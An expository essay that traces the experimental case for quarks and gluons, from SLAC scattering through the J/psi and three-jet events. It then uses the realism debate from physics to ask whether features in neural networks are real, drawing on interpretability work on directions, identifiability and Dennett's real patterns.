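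This lets us work out which parton the electron hit. In an elastic collision with a stationary particle of mass m, an electron loses Q² ÷ (2m) of energy. If the electron loses energy ν to a parton whose mass is a fraction of the proton's mass M, that fraction must be Q² ÷ (2Mν), which is x. In Feynman's fast-moving frame, x is the share of the proton's momentum that the parton carries. The electron in the earlier example had a Q² of 5.2 GeV² and lost 7 GeV, so it must have hit a parton with about 39 per cent of the momentum.

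The chance of scattering is proportional to the square of the parton's charge, so

F₂(x) = x × (sum over kinds of parton of charge² × number at that x)

Feynman did not specify what the partons were. Some physicists proposed that they were quarks, and others that they were point-like protons, neutrons and mesons.

Scaling alone did not establish that partons existed, because, according to Riordan, two rival approaches could also account for it. Electrons and protons interact by exchanging a photon. In vector dominance, the photon first turns into a meson, such as a rho, which then collides with the proton as any hadron would. In diffractive models, the electron scatters from the proton as a whole. Neither approach required anything small and hard inside the proton.

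### Spin and the neutron

If partons were quarks, they had to have spin 1/2 and charges of 2/3 and −1/3. Some of the theorists who devised tests of the quark model wanted it to fail. Bjorken and Kurt Gottfried constructed sum rules, which predict totals that experimenters can measure. Friedman quotes Gottfried as saying in 1967 that they had done so "in the hope of destroying the quark model".

The test of spin uses magnetism. A charged particle with spin acts as a small magnet, which matters most when electrons scatter through large angles. For point-like particles of spin 1/2, theory determines the strength of the magnet, so the two structure functions should obey

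νW₂ = 2xMW₁

Curtis Callan and David Gross derived this relation in November 1968. A particle without spin has no magnetism, so if all the charged partons were spinless, W₁ would be zero.

To measure W₁ and W₂ separately, the team compared collisions with the same ν and Q² at several angles, which required different beam energies. They expressed the result as R, the proton's tendency to absorb photons polarised along their direction of travel divided by its tendency to absorb photons polarised across it. R should be small for partons of spin 1/2 and infinite for spinless ones. Under vector dominance, R had to be large and grow in proportion to Q².

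The first published value, in 1970, was 0.2 ± 0.2. Despite the large uncertainty, this was enough to distinguish between the alternatives, because they predicted such different values. Kendall calls the results "totally incompatible" with vector dominance. The results allowed for a few spinless charged partons, but most had to have spin 1/2. Later data agreed well with the Callan-Gross relation, except at low Q², where theorists expected it to fail.

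From 1970 the team also compared protons with neutrons. Free neutrons decay within minutes, so the physicists used deuterium, whose nucleus contains one proton and one neutron, and subtracted the scattering from hydrogen. In the simplest quark model, in which the proton is up, up, down and the neutron is up, down, down, adding the squares of the charges gives

proton: 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1

neutron: 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3

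so the neutron should scatter electrons two-thirds as often.

This assumes that up and down quarks share the momentum in the same way, which they may not. Let u and d be the numbers of up and down quarks in the proton at some value of x. The neutron has these numbers the other way round, and up quarks count four times as much as down quarks because their charge is twice as large. The ratio is therefore

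neutron ÷ proton = (u + 4d) ÷ (4u + d)

The ratio is 1/4 if the proton has only up quarks at that x, and 4 if it has only down quarks. The same limits hold for antiquarks. Strange quarks add equally to the proton and the neutron, so they can only bring the ratio closer to 1. No mix of quarks can take the ratio below 1/4, so a reliable measurement of 0.1 would have refuted quarks with these charges.

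The measured ratio was close to 1 at small x and fell to about 0.3 at the largest x the team could extract it for. This ruled out diffractive models, which predicted a ratio of 1 everywhere. The quark model allowed 0.3, but that was uncomfortably close to its lower limit and implies that at large x the proton contains nearly twenty up quarks for each down quark. The ratio was also hardest to measure at large x, because protons and neutrons move inside deuterium and the correction for this motion was more than 10 per cent when x was above 0.6.

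At small x, physicists explained the ratio of 1 by adding a "sea" of short-lived pairs of quarks and antiquarks, which is the same in protons and neutrons. This made the model more flexible and so harder to refute. But the sea could only move the ratio towards 1, so a value below 1/4 would still have refuted the model.

### Neutrinos and the missing momentum

The total area under the F₂ curve was too small. In the parton model, this area is the sum of each parton's squared charge multiplied by its average share of the momentum. If the proton consists of three quarks with a third of the momentum each, the area should be

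1/3 × (4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3

The measured area was about 0.18, and adding a sea of quarks and antiquarks did not remove the discrepancy.

Either the partons had smaller charges than quarks, or they carried only about half of the momentum. Physicists could not tell from the electron data which explanation was right, because the area depends on charge and momentum multiplied together. Chemists had faced the same problem when they could measure the proportions in water but knew neither its formula nor the weight of an oxygen atom. To separate charge from momentum, physicists needed a projectile whose scattering did not depend on electric charge.

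Neutrinos have no electric charge and interact with quarks only through the weak force, which acts with the same strength on quarks of charge 2/3 and −1/3. Neutrinos are difficult to use because nearly all of them pass through matter without hitting anything. CERN's detector Gargamelle was a chamber about five metres long, filled with 12,000 litres of liquid freon, in which charged particles left trails of bubbles. When a neutrino hit a proton or neutron, physicists could reconstruct the collision from the trails.

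They found that the rate of collisions rose in proportion to the neutrino's energy, as it should for point-like targets. They could then compare the neutrino structure function with the one from SLAC. In a target with equal numbers of protons and neutrons, up and down quarks are equally common. Neutrinos count each of them with a weight of 1, while electrons count them with a weight equal to the square of the charge. The electron structure function should therefore be smaller by the average of the squared charges:

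[(2/3)² + (1/3)²] ÷ 2 = (4/9 + 1/9) ÷ 2 = 5/18

which is about 0.28. The share of the momentum that quarks carry affects both measurements equally, so it cancels. When physicists multiplied the SLAC data by 18/5, the two curves coincided, though the neutrino data had much larger errors.

This was a risky test for quarks. If the two kinds of constituent had charges of 1 and 0, like the proton and neutron in Sakata's earlier model, the average squared charge would have been 1/2 instead of 5/18. The result was therefore evidence against simple schemes with whole-number charges. But in 1965 Moo-Young Han and Yoichiro Nambu had proposed a more elaborate scheme, in which each kind of quark has three versions, with whole-number charges that average 2/3 or −1/3. At moderate energies electron scattering would depend only on this average charge, so the result did not rule out their scheme.

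Like the quark model, extended versions of vector dominance gave a ratio of 5/18, and they derived it from an assumption about photons that was already known to be roughly true. Physicists could not have chosen between the two theories from the comparison between electrons and neutrinos alone. The small value of R was the reason to prefer quarks.

Once physicists had evidence for the charges, they could explain the small area under F₂. The area under the neutrino curve gives the quarks' share of the momentum without any assumption about electric charge, and that share was about half. Amsler obtains 0.43 from later neutrino experiments. The rest of the momentum had to belong to something that neither electrons nor neutrinos could hit. Theorists had already suggested that neutral particles called gluons hold the quarks together, and they attributed the missing momentum to them.

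Momentum is conserved, so if quarks carry half of the proton's momentum, something else must carry the other half. Gluons could still look like an excuse, since they solved the problem by being undetectable. The data supported the existence of some neutral constituent quite strongly, but gave much less support to the idea that it was the particle that binds quarks.

Physicists also used neutrino data to count quarks. Neutrinos and antineutrinos interact differently with quarks and antiquarks, so physicists could combine the two kinds of data to find how many more quarks than antiquarks a proton or neutron contains. The quark-antiquark pairs in the sea cancel out of this difference, and the result was consistent with three, as in the 1964 scheme.

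*Neutron and proton structure today* (2001) notes that Gargamelle's collisions typically had very low momentum transfer, lower even than those at SLAC. This weakened the Gargamelle evidence, because the parton model treats quarks as free only when momentum transfer is high, and it was not obvious that the model should work so well in these collisions.

### Using partons without believing in them

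Some physicists preferred to use the results without assuming that partons were real. In 1971 Gell-Mann and Harald Fritzsch took equations for free quarks, extracted the relations that applied to deep inelastic scattering, and made no claim that protons contain free quarks. Gell-Mann summed this up by saying that "Nature reads books on free field theory". He had earlier compared this method to cooking with veal and then throwing the veal away.

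Jaffe, then a graduate student at SLAC, describes this as the conservative approach. It reproduced the scaling results, but physicists could apply it only to deep inelastic scattering and to collisions between electrons and positrons. The parton model was less rigorous but had wider uses. In the early 1970s, for example, experimenters at CERN collided protons with protons and found orders of magnitude more particles at wide angles than the usual theories of hadrons allowed. The parton model explained the excess as the result of occasional collisions between a parton in one proton and a parton in the other.

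Physicists had now found signs of the same small objects with electrons, which act through the electromagnetic force, with neutrinos, which act through the weak force, and with protons, which act through the strong force. This agreement is a better argument for the reality of partons than scaling was. An instrumentalist could accept F₂ as a summary of the SLAC data, just as Mach could have accepted Perrin's twelve equations, but had no explanation of why the same calculating device worked in all three cases.

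The agreement was less exact than the agreement on N. The proton collisions showed that protons contain something hard, but did not measure its charge or spin. Most of the detailed evidence for quarks came from comparing the electron and neutrino data.

### Free particles that never come out

The partons matched the quarks of 1964 in spin and charge but not in mass or number. The quark model of hadron masses treats the proton as exactly three quarks, each with a mass of about 300 MeV. According to *Probing the transverse spin of quarks in deep inelastic scattering*, the quarks that electrons hit have masses of only a few MeV, and the proton also contains a huge number of quark-antiquark pairs and gluons. Physicists now distinguish "constituent" quarks, which they use to calculate the properties of hadrons, from the "current" quarks of scattering experiments. The scattering experiments were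 therefore good evidence that quarks exist, but they did not confirm that the proton contains only three heavy quarks.

Scaling also turned out to be approximate. *Inelastic Electron Scattering from Hydrogen at 50° and 60°* (Atwood, Bloom and colleagues, 1976) extended the measurements to a Q² of 30.5 GeV² and found that W₁ decreased as Q² rose at the same x. Amsler calls the discovery of scaling a stroke of luck, because the deviations from it are much stronger at very low and very high x. He compares it to Rutherford's luck in having alpha particles too slow to enter the nucleus, where they would not have followed his simple law.

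In the early 1970s the greater puzzle was why scaling held so well. The parton model treated quarks as free during a collision, yet the force between them had to be strong, because nobody had knocked one out of a proton. David Gross recalls in *Twenty Five Years of Asymptotic Freedom* that by 1969 he was "totally convinced of the reality of quarks". He also realised that, in the kind of theory physicists used to describe forces between particles, scaling could be exact only if the quarks did not interact.

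## Charm, jets and the quark that cannot be isolated

By 1973 the scattering experiments had shown that protons contain small objects with the spin and charges of quarks. Yet *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (Franz Gross, Eberhard Klempt and colleagues, 2022) reports that most physicists remained unconvinced, because they found it hard to accept a particle that exists but never appears. Baryons made of three identical quarks still seemed to break the exclusion principle. Over the next six years a new theory of the strong force removed these difficulties, and experiments with colliding electrons and positrons (the antiparticles of electrons) gave physicists evidence they could not get from scattering.

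### Colour

To solve the problem with the exclusion principle, several groups of theorists independently proposed in 1964 and 1965, in different forms, that each kind of quark comes in three versions. Gell-Mann later named this property colour, though it is unrelated to visible colour. If one of the three up quarks in a delta baryon is red, one green and one blue, no two share a state.

On its own this looked like an excuse, because nobody could observe colour directly. Every known hadron is neutral in colour, since it contains either one quark of each colour or a quark and an antiquark of matching colours. But colour did change the results of some calculations. The neutral pion, for example, decays into two photons, and the calculated decay rate is 3² = 9 times higher with three colours than with one. Only the higher rate agrees with experiment (Ali and Kramer, 2010, *Jets and QCD*).

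### Asymptotic freedom and confinement

Colour also provided a source for the strong force. In quantum chromodynamics (QCD), which theorists developed in 1972 and 1973, quarks attract each other by exchanging gluons, much as electric charges interact by exchanging photons. Unlike photons, which have no electric charge, gluons carry colour, so they also act on each other.

This makes the force behave in an unusual way. Short-lived pairs of charged particles surround any electric charge and partly hide it, so the charge looks weaker from far away. Pairs of quarks and antiquarks hide colour in the same way, but gluons have the opposite effect, and theirs is larger. The closer a probe gets to a quark, the less colour it finds. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, showed that the force between quarks therefore fades at short distances, a property called asymptotic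 freedom. The strength of the force is approximately

α = 12π ÷ [(33 − 2n) × ln(Q² ÷ Λ²)]

where Q is the momentum transfer, n is the number of kinds of quark, and Λ is a constant of about 0.2 GeV that experimenters have to measure. The 33 comes from the gluons and the −2n from the quarks. With four kinds of quark, α is 0.33 at a momentum transfer of 2 GeV and 0.16 at 20 GeV. With seventeen kinds, 33 − 2n would be negative and the force would no longer fade.

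An electron that hits a proton hard probes very short distances, where quarks barely interact. This is why scaling held so well. But α falls slowly and never reaches zero, so scaling should fail slightly. Theorists calculated how, and later experiments confirmed the calculation. Rajasekaran points out that none of the older kinds of field theory is asymptotically free. The scattering results therefore gave physicists a strong reason to choose the newer, asymptotically free kind.

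At larger distances the force does not fade. The field between a quark and an antiquark forms a narrow tube, which gains about 1 GeV of energy for each femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) of its length. This is a steady pull equal to the weight of about 16 tonnes. When the tube reaches about 1.2 femtometres, it holds enough energy to create a new quark and antiquark. It then breaks, and each of the old particles pairs up with a new one. Pulling on a quark therefore produces more mesons, just as cutting a bar magnet in two produces two magnets and not a separate north pole.

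Confinement answered most of the early objections to quarks, but in 1973 it was still a conjecture. The usual methods of calculation work only where the force is weak, so nobody could derive confinement from the equations of QCD. Heinrich Leutwyler, who helped formulate the theory, recalls that many physicists thought it "a wild speculation". Computer calculations later supported the picture of a tube that stretches and breaks.

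### The J/psi

On 11 November 1974 teams at Brookhaven and SLAC announced the discovery of the same new meson, which one team called J and the other psi. Physicists at Frascati in Italy confirmed it three days later, and within another week SLAC had found a heavier relative. The J/psi's long life surprised physicists more than its mass of 3.1 GeV, which is over three times the proton's.

The shorter a particle's life, the more its measured mass varies from one decay to the next. Physicists call this spread the particle's width. The rho meson has a width of about 150 MeV. Heavier mesons can usually decay in more ways, so the heavier J/psi should have been at least as wide. Its width is only about 0.09 MeV, which means it lives more than a thousand times longer than the rho.

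The explanation was a fourth quark, charm, which theorists had already proposed to explain why certain kaon decays are rare. The J/psi consists of a charm quark and its antiquark. In Zweig's account of meson decay, each should leave in a separate charmed meson, but the lightest pair of charmed mesons has a mass of 3.73 GeV, more than the J/psi's own mass. The quark and antiquark must therefore annihilate each other. Zweig had ruled out such annihilation for the phi meson, but QCD explains why it is rare. The pair has to turn into three gluons, and each gluon multiplies the rate by α. At this energy α is about 0.3, so the three gluons together multiply the rate by about 0.03.

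A related meson at 3.77 GeV is just heavy enough to decay into charmed mesons, and its width is about 27 MeV, some 300 times that of the J/psi. Physicists found the same pattern with the upsilon, a meson of 9.46 GeV made of a fifth quark, bottom, and its antiquark. The upsilon is too light to decay into a pair of bottom mesons, and it is also very narrow.

Charm quarks are heavy enough to move fairly slowly inside the J/psi, so physicists could calculate its possible states much as they do for a hydrogen atom. Theorists at Cornell wrote the energy of the pair at a distance r as

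V(r) = −a/r + σr

The first term is an attraction like the one between electric charges, and the second is the steady pull of the tube. The resulting energy levels matched the family of mesons that experimenters were finding. According to Franz Gross and colleagues, physicists then accepted QCD so suddenly that they now speak of the "November revolution". Until then confinement had mainly served to explain why experimenters found no isolated quarks, but in the Cornell formula it helped to determine the masses of particles that they could produce and measure.

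### Hadrons and muons

Colliders also gave physicists a way of counting colours. When an electron and a positron destroy each other, they can produce any charged particle together with its antiparticle, at a rate proportional to the square of the particle's charge. Muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron with a charge of −1, provide a standard for comparison. A quark and antiquark turn into hadrons, so

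R = (rate of producing hadrons) ÷ (rate of producing muon pairs) = number of colours × sum of squared quark charges

With up, down and strange quarks in three colours, this gives

R = 3 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 2

At energies high enough to make charmed mesons, charm adds another 4/9:

R = 3 × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9) = 10/3

Without colour, the two values would be 2/3 and 10/9.

Ali and Kramer report that the measured ratio follows this pattern. It is nearly flat apart from sharp peaks at particles such as the J/psi, and it rises when the energy becomes high enough to produce a new kind of quark. In *A Measurement of the Total Cross Section for e+e- → hadrons*, Ammar, Baringer and colleagues report a ratio of 3.56 ± 0.07 at 10.52 GeV, just below the energy needed to make pairs of bottom mesons. This is 7 per cent above 10/3. Some excess is expected because the quarks can give off gluons, which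 multiplies the rate by roughly 1 + α/π. Other experiments put α at about 0.18 at this energy. With the smaller corrections included, the prediction rises by 6 per cent to 3.53.

We can also work backwards from R to the number of colours. Dividing 3.56 by 10/9 and then by 1.06 gives 3.02. The exclusion principle requires at least three colours and the decay of the pion requires three, so three different arguments agree. This resembles the agreement on Avogadro's number, but there are fewer methods here, and the pion and R calculations both assume that quarks have fractional charges.

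The early measurements of R were much less accurate. *Quest for precision in hadronic cross sections at low energy* (2009) reports that later results from the CLEO detector at Cornell, which have systematic errors of about 2 per cent, agree with those from two other detectors but clearly disagree with those from MARK I, the SLAC detector of the 1970s. The original data were good enough to rule out quarks without colour, but not to confirm that R was 10/3.

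### Two jets and three

If a collision produces a fast quark, confinement should turn it into a narrow spray of hadrons, called a jet, that travels in roughly the quark's direction. A quark and antiquark fly apart in opposite directions, so there should be two jets back to back. At low energies the jets are too wide to tell apart. Each hadron has a sideways momentum of about 0.35 GeV, and a 4 GeV collision produces about six particles, from which Ali and Kramer estimate that a jet spreads about

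0.35 × 6 ÷ 4 = 0.53 radians

or 30 degrees, to each side of its centre. The number of particles grows only slowly with energy, so jets become narrower as the energy rises.

In 1975 physicists using MARK I looked for jets with a quantity called sphericity, which is 0 if all the particles travel along one line and close to 1 if they fly out evenly in all directions. At 3.0 GeV the data fitted a two-jet model and a model without jets equally well. At 6.2 and 7.4 GeV they favoured the two-jet model. The physicists then measured the angle θ between the jets and the beam. The number of jets at each angle should be proportional to

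1 + A cos²θ

where A is 1 for particles of spin 1/2 and −1 for spinless ones. They found 0.97 ± 0.14. Scattering experiments had already given quarks a spin of 1/2, but those experiments probed quarks inside protons, whereas these quarks had come from the annihilation of an electron and a positron.

Jets also carry traces of fractional charge. Every hadron in a jet has a whole-number charge, and so does the jet, but the average charge over many jets need not be a whole number. The theoretical average is about 0.60 for jets started by up quarks and −0.40 for those started by down quarks, close to the quarks' own charges of 2/3 and −1/3. Experimenters at CERN later used jet charges to work out which kind of quark had started a jet.

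If quarks can give off gluons, an energetic gluon should sometimes make a third jet. Theorists, including John Ellis, predicted this in 1976. In June 1979 Sau Lan Wu brought a printout of the first three-jet event from PETRA, a collider in Hamburg, to a conference in Norway. A single event could have been a fluctuation, as Ellis points out in *The Discovery of the Gluon* (2014), but by the end of August all four PETRA experiments had evidence of three-jet events. According to *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e- collider* (2022), one of them had recorded 287 collisions that produced hadrons, and the particles lay close to a single plane in more of these than chance variation among two-jet events could explain.

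The third jet could not have come from another quark, because the collision starts with a whole-number spin and the spins of three spin-1/2 particles cannot add up to a whole number. Further measurements showed that the particle behind the third jet has no electric charge and a spin of 1, as QCD requires of gluons. Theorists had proposed gluons as carriers of the force between quarks, and then attributed the proton's missing momentum to them. The third jet was evidence for gluons that did not depend on the missing momentum. At the press conference, a journalist asked which of the three jets was the gluon. There is no certain answer for a single event, because the theory gives only probabilities.

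### What changed physicists' minds

The physicist and historian Michael Riordan worked on the MIT-SLAC experiments as a student. In *Are Quarks and Gluons Real?* (Riordan, 2025), he says that quarks were the best explanation of the scattering data by 1973, but that the "strikingly visual evidence" of jets finally convinced physicists, together with the statistical evidence that had built up by then. Rajasekaran, and Franz Gross and colleagues, date physicists' acceptance of quarks earlier, to the discovery of the J/psi.

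These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate quarks from gluons, since Riordan is writing about both. The J/psi seems to have persuaded most physicists that quarks existed, but there was little direct evidence for gluons before the three-jet events. Riordan is probably right that pictures mattered, but nobody could see the jets of 1975 by eye, and the physicists who found them had to compare sphericities with a model. Even in the clear pictures from PETRA, the tracks belong to ordinary hadrons, and they count as evidence for quarks only if we accept some theory of how quarks turn into hadrons.

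### Hacking's test

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in the early 1980s that we should believe in the things we can use to manipulate other things, whether or not we trust our theories about them. The idea came to him from a Stanford experiment in which physicists looked for free quarks on tiny balls of niobium and adjusted the charge on a ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded, "if you can spray them then they are real." By this test, electrons counted as real, but quarks did not yet.

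Nobody can spray quarks. A defender of quarks could reply that physicists use proton beams to supply quarks and gluons, whose collisions produce other particles, such as the top quark. But to plan such an experiment, physicists need to know how quarks share the proton's momentum, which they cannot work out without a theory.

In *Non-defensible Middle Ground for Experimental Realism*, Michela Massimi argues that experiment without theory cannot justify belief in coloured quarks, so anyone who believes in them must also be a realist about some theory. The production ratio R illustrates her point. Experimenters at 10.52 GeV found 3.56 times as many hadron events as muon pairs, but they needed the quarks' charges and a theory of how quarks and gluons behave to turn this into a count of colours. Perrin needed theory too, but he was protected against circular reasoning because his measurements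 could have disagreed. The measurement of R has the same protection, since it could have implied 1.7 colours.

A different objection applies even to electrons. Hacking wanted to avoid arguing that a theory must be true because it best explains the success of science, since critics doubt that form of argument. Reiner (1995), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, replies that Hacking relies on the same kind of inference. An experimenter sees only that the charge on the ball has changed, and electrons are the best explanation of the change. This seems right, so manipulation does not let us avoid inference. But an inference about electrons does not have to support a conclusion about science as a whole. Manipulation can still be unusually good evidence, because a rival explanation has to account for every effect the experimenter can produce at will.

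### Pickering and the role of choice

In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), Andrew Pickering, a physicist turned sociologist, argued that the evidence did not force physicists to accept quarks. They had to decide which results to trust and which problems to work on, and they tended to choose work that suited their skills. Theorists and experimenters then kept giving each other new projects. On this view, a community that had made other choices might have built an equally good physics without quarks.

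Physicists did make such choices, and some worked within a different framework. *Two Shades of Quark Color* (2025) describes a rival conception of colour at Dubna in the Soviet Union, which treated hadrons as wholes rather than building them from quarks and gluons. It argues that QCD's later success has obscured this alternative. Its main example is a series of experiments at Fermilab, near Chicago, which physicists designed and interpreted without QCD between 1970 and 1978.

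But the community's preferences do not explain the outcome very well, because at first they ran against quarks. When the SLAC experiments began, the quark hypothesis "stood far down the list of particle theories", according to Physics Today's *science fashions and scientific fact*. Physicists also kept data that fitted the theory poorly, such as MARK I's values of R, and later detectors with smaller errors brought the measurements into line. A follower of Pickering could reply that the later experimenters knew what answer to expect. This is a fair worry about any one measurement, but it is less plausible for the narrow width of the J/psi, which nobody was looking for. To be convincing, the strong form of Pickering's claim needs an actual theory without quarks that predicts the charmed mesons and the third jet as well as QCD does. The Dubna programme shows only that physicists could do useful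 work without QCD.

### Believing in something nobody can isolate

Physicists who accepted quarks gave up Gell-Mann's requirement that a "real" particle can be observed on its own. They also had to give up some of their usual questions about particles. They can find an electron's mass from the energy and momentum of a free electron, but there are no free quarks. A quark's mass is a parameter in the equations of QCD, and its value depends on the conventions and energy scale physicists choose. Leutwyler explains that only the ratios of quark masses are physical quantities. The strange quark, for example, is about 27 times as heavy as the average of the up and down quarks. The amount of colour a quark carries also depends on how closely physicists probe it.

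A quark's spin and electric charge do not vary in this way, and neither does the number of colours. The evidence from scattering, jets and the production ratio agrees on these properties. So one can believe that protons contain quarks without thinking of a quark as a tiny ball stuck inside. A constructive empiricist can still use QCD without believing in quarks or any other unobservable thing. But the fact that nobody has isolated a quark is no longer a good argument against quarks, because nobody ever will if QCD is right.

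Anyone could abuse such an argument by inventing a constituent of matter and adding that it can never be isolated. Physicists had better grounds for believing in quarks because they used the same theory to calculate the ratio of hadron to muon production and how often a third jet appears, and experiments could have contradicted either calculation.

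## What realists and instrumentalists about features claim

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, whereas they cannot take a quark out of a proton. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Researchers still disagree about features because they can divide the same numbers into parts in many ways. Realists think one division, or a few, is better than the rest because of facts about the network itself. Instrumentalists think divisions are tools, and that researchers should use whichever suits the job.

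### What full access changes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to propose both to explain what they observe. The comparison is less apt for checking a proposal. Once someone proposes the direction (1, −1), anyone can calculate its exact strength in any activation, whereas Perrin could only estimate Avogadro's number. Even a constructive empiricist who accepts the printed activations has no reason to be agnostic about a quantity calculated from them.

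Chemists who believed in atoms could not look inside a molecule to choose between HO and H₂O, but researchers with full access to a network can test two explanations that predict different outputs for some input, or after some change to the activations. There are far too many possible tests to run them all, so such disagreements may persist in practice. No test can choose between two explanations that make all the same predictions, such as the two sums for the activation (4, 2).

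### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Whether features exist depends partly on what people mean by the word. In *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, Votsis uses "features" for a model's variables. Every model has variables, so features in this sense exist. The same is true if "feature" means an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, because an autoencoder of this kind always produces a dictionary.

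Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Researchers need an experiment to show that something meets this definition, but the experiment can be easy. Suppose again that a layer has two neurons and the next layer subtracts the second value from the first, and that a higher output means the network is more confident that a picture contains a dog. Pushing the activation along (1, −1) raises the output, and so does pushing it along (1, 0). Every direction changes the output except (1, 1) and its opposite. If several of these directions also help to predict dogs, they all count as features. Barez and colleagues accept this consequence, and note that a direction which makes a language model refuse requests may be only one of several structures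 that represent refusal. Their definition makes it almost certain that features exist, but leaves open whether any set of them is privileged.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than this. They describe features as the relevant variables in the network's computation, and they adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern represents a property. The property must be readable from the pattern, removing that information must make the network perform worse, and planting the pattern in the network's activations must be a way to make it mistake an input for one with the property. The total of the two neurons in the example fails the second condition, since a probe can read it but the next layer ignores it. These conditions rule out many candidates, though (1, 0) and (1, −1) could both still pass. Only the phrase "variables in the network's computation", and not the three conditions, expresses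 what realists and instrumentalists disagree about.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The weak version is that networks represent some concepts this way. The strong version is that directions are the best representation of every concept, and that an activation is approximately a sum of them. The strong feature hypothesis goes a little further: the network computes entirely with such directions, and people can understand the meaning of each one on its own. If so, a complete list of features would describe everything the network represents, and someone could check the network for dangerous knowledge by reading the list.

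Probes and steering provide good evidence for the weak version. They provide poor evidence for the strong version, because a method that can detect only directions will miss whatever else is there. Examining what the directions leave out is more informative. Barez and colleagues cite many representations that single directions describe badly, and conclude that the linear picture is a useful approximation in some settings.

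Lewis Smith, whom they cite for the distinction between the two versions, has raised several objections to the strong one. The first is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog", for example, could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. Or suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. Six directions describe everything it does, but a larger dictionary could treat each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue circle", as a separate feature. A large enough dictionary could have an entry for every example in the data.

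Smith also points out that a network might use internal variables that correspond to nothing in the input, like the counter a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. Researchers who label features by looking at the inputs that activate them would have trouble recognising a counter.

His third objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player who looked up a stored rule for moving knights would still have to know how to apply it. If applying each rule required looking up another, the process would never end, so some knowledge has to consist in how the system works. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through future positions, without storing the reason for its preference.

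The first two objections are compatible with a computation that runs entirely on directions, and only cast doubt on whether those directions form a unique and readable list. The third is more damaging because even the two-neuron example has some tacit knowledge. The activation contains 4 and 2, but the instruction to subtract is in the weights, so a catalogue of activation directions will not include it. The strong hypothesis is therefore false if it means that features contain everything a network knows. It could still be true of the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next.

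### Mechanistic realism

Mechanistic realism is the view that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. A mechanistic realist can accept that some variables in the algorithm are not directions in activation space.

Two programs can add up the numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One adds them in turn and passes through 1, 3, 6 and so on. The other multiplies 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and then halves it. Both give 5,050, but anyone who can see the intermediate results can tell which program is running. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well.

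Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there must be something in a network for explanations of it to match. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities from its training data, and must use some internal structure to do so. This is a good argument that the structure exists, but it does not show that only one description of it is correct, or that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the claim that people could understand it as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also concede that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone needs. A realist can accept this, because the network may still determine which explanation is best once someone has chosen the level of precision.

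### The identifiability argument

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions. They had tested so many points in its brain that some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since several of its methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The paper attributes much of this problem to a lack of identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

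Suppose the second neuron's value is half the first's in every input tested, as in (4, 2) and (6, 3). One probe outputs "yes" when the first neuron is above 3, and another does so when the second is above 1.5. The two probes will agree on every input tested but disagree on (4, 0). The paper calls this underspecification, and it mainly affects methods that only read activations.

Suppose a network outputs "yes" if either of two neurons is on, and both are on for every input tested. Deleting just one neuron does not change the output. A researcher who looks for the smallest part of the network that is enough to produce the output will find two answers, one for each neuron. This problem, called overdetermination, affects methods that intervene on the network. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help when both are equally simple. Researchers need a richer set of interventions, such as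 deleting both neurons together.

The paper argues, without rejecting realism, that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so realists need identifiability as much as anyone. This is right about any specific algorithm, since realism requires evidence that justifies belief. But realists can accept less than a complete answer. In the example with two neurons, the correct explanation is that either neuron is enough, and the problem arose from insisting on the smallest sufficient part. Realists can also limit their belief to what all the surviving explanations have in common. Physicists already do something similar with quark masses, whose values depend on convention although their ratios do not.

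*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows researchers to count explanations as the same when they differ only by an acceptable symmetry, so not every difference between explanations is a conflict. For instance, doubling the length of a direction and halving its multiplier changes nothing that matters. The hard cases are those in which people disagree about whether a difference matters.

### Real patterns

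Dennett proposed a view between realism and instrumentalism in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He held that a pattern in data is real if it provides a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. One of his examples was the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. A "glider" is a group of five lit squares that regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict that an undisturbed glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without working out the steps in between. We can see every square, as we can read every number in a network, but it still makes sense to say that gliders exist.

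On this view, a feature in a network is real if a description of activations that uses it is more compact and predicts better than rival descriptions. The test needs compactness as well as accuracy, because the full list of weights predicts every output perfectly without explaining them.

Smith's coloured shapes show how the test could work. Both dictionaries can describe the same nine inputs, but one has six entries, for the colours and shapes, and the other has nine, one for each combination. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the numbers would be 200 and 10,000. The shorter dictionary also lets a researcher predict the network's response to a blue triangle before recording it, by adding the directions for "blue" and "triangle". The prediction would fail if the network had given each combination an unrelated direction, so the preference for six features depends on the network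 and not only on the researcher's taste. Sparseness, however, favours the larger dictionary here, because it needs only one active entry for each input and the smaller one needs two.

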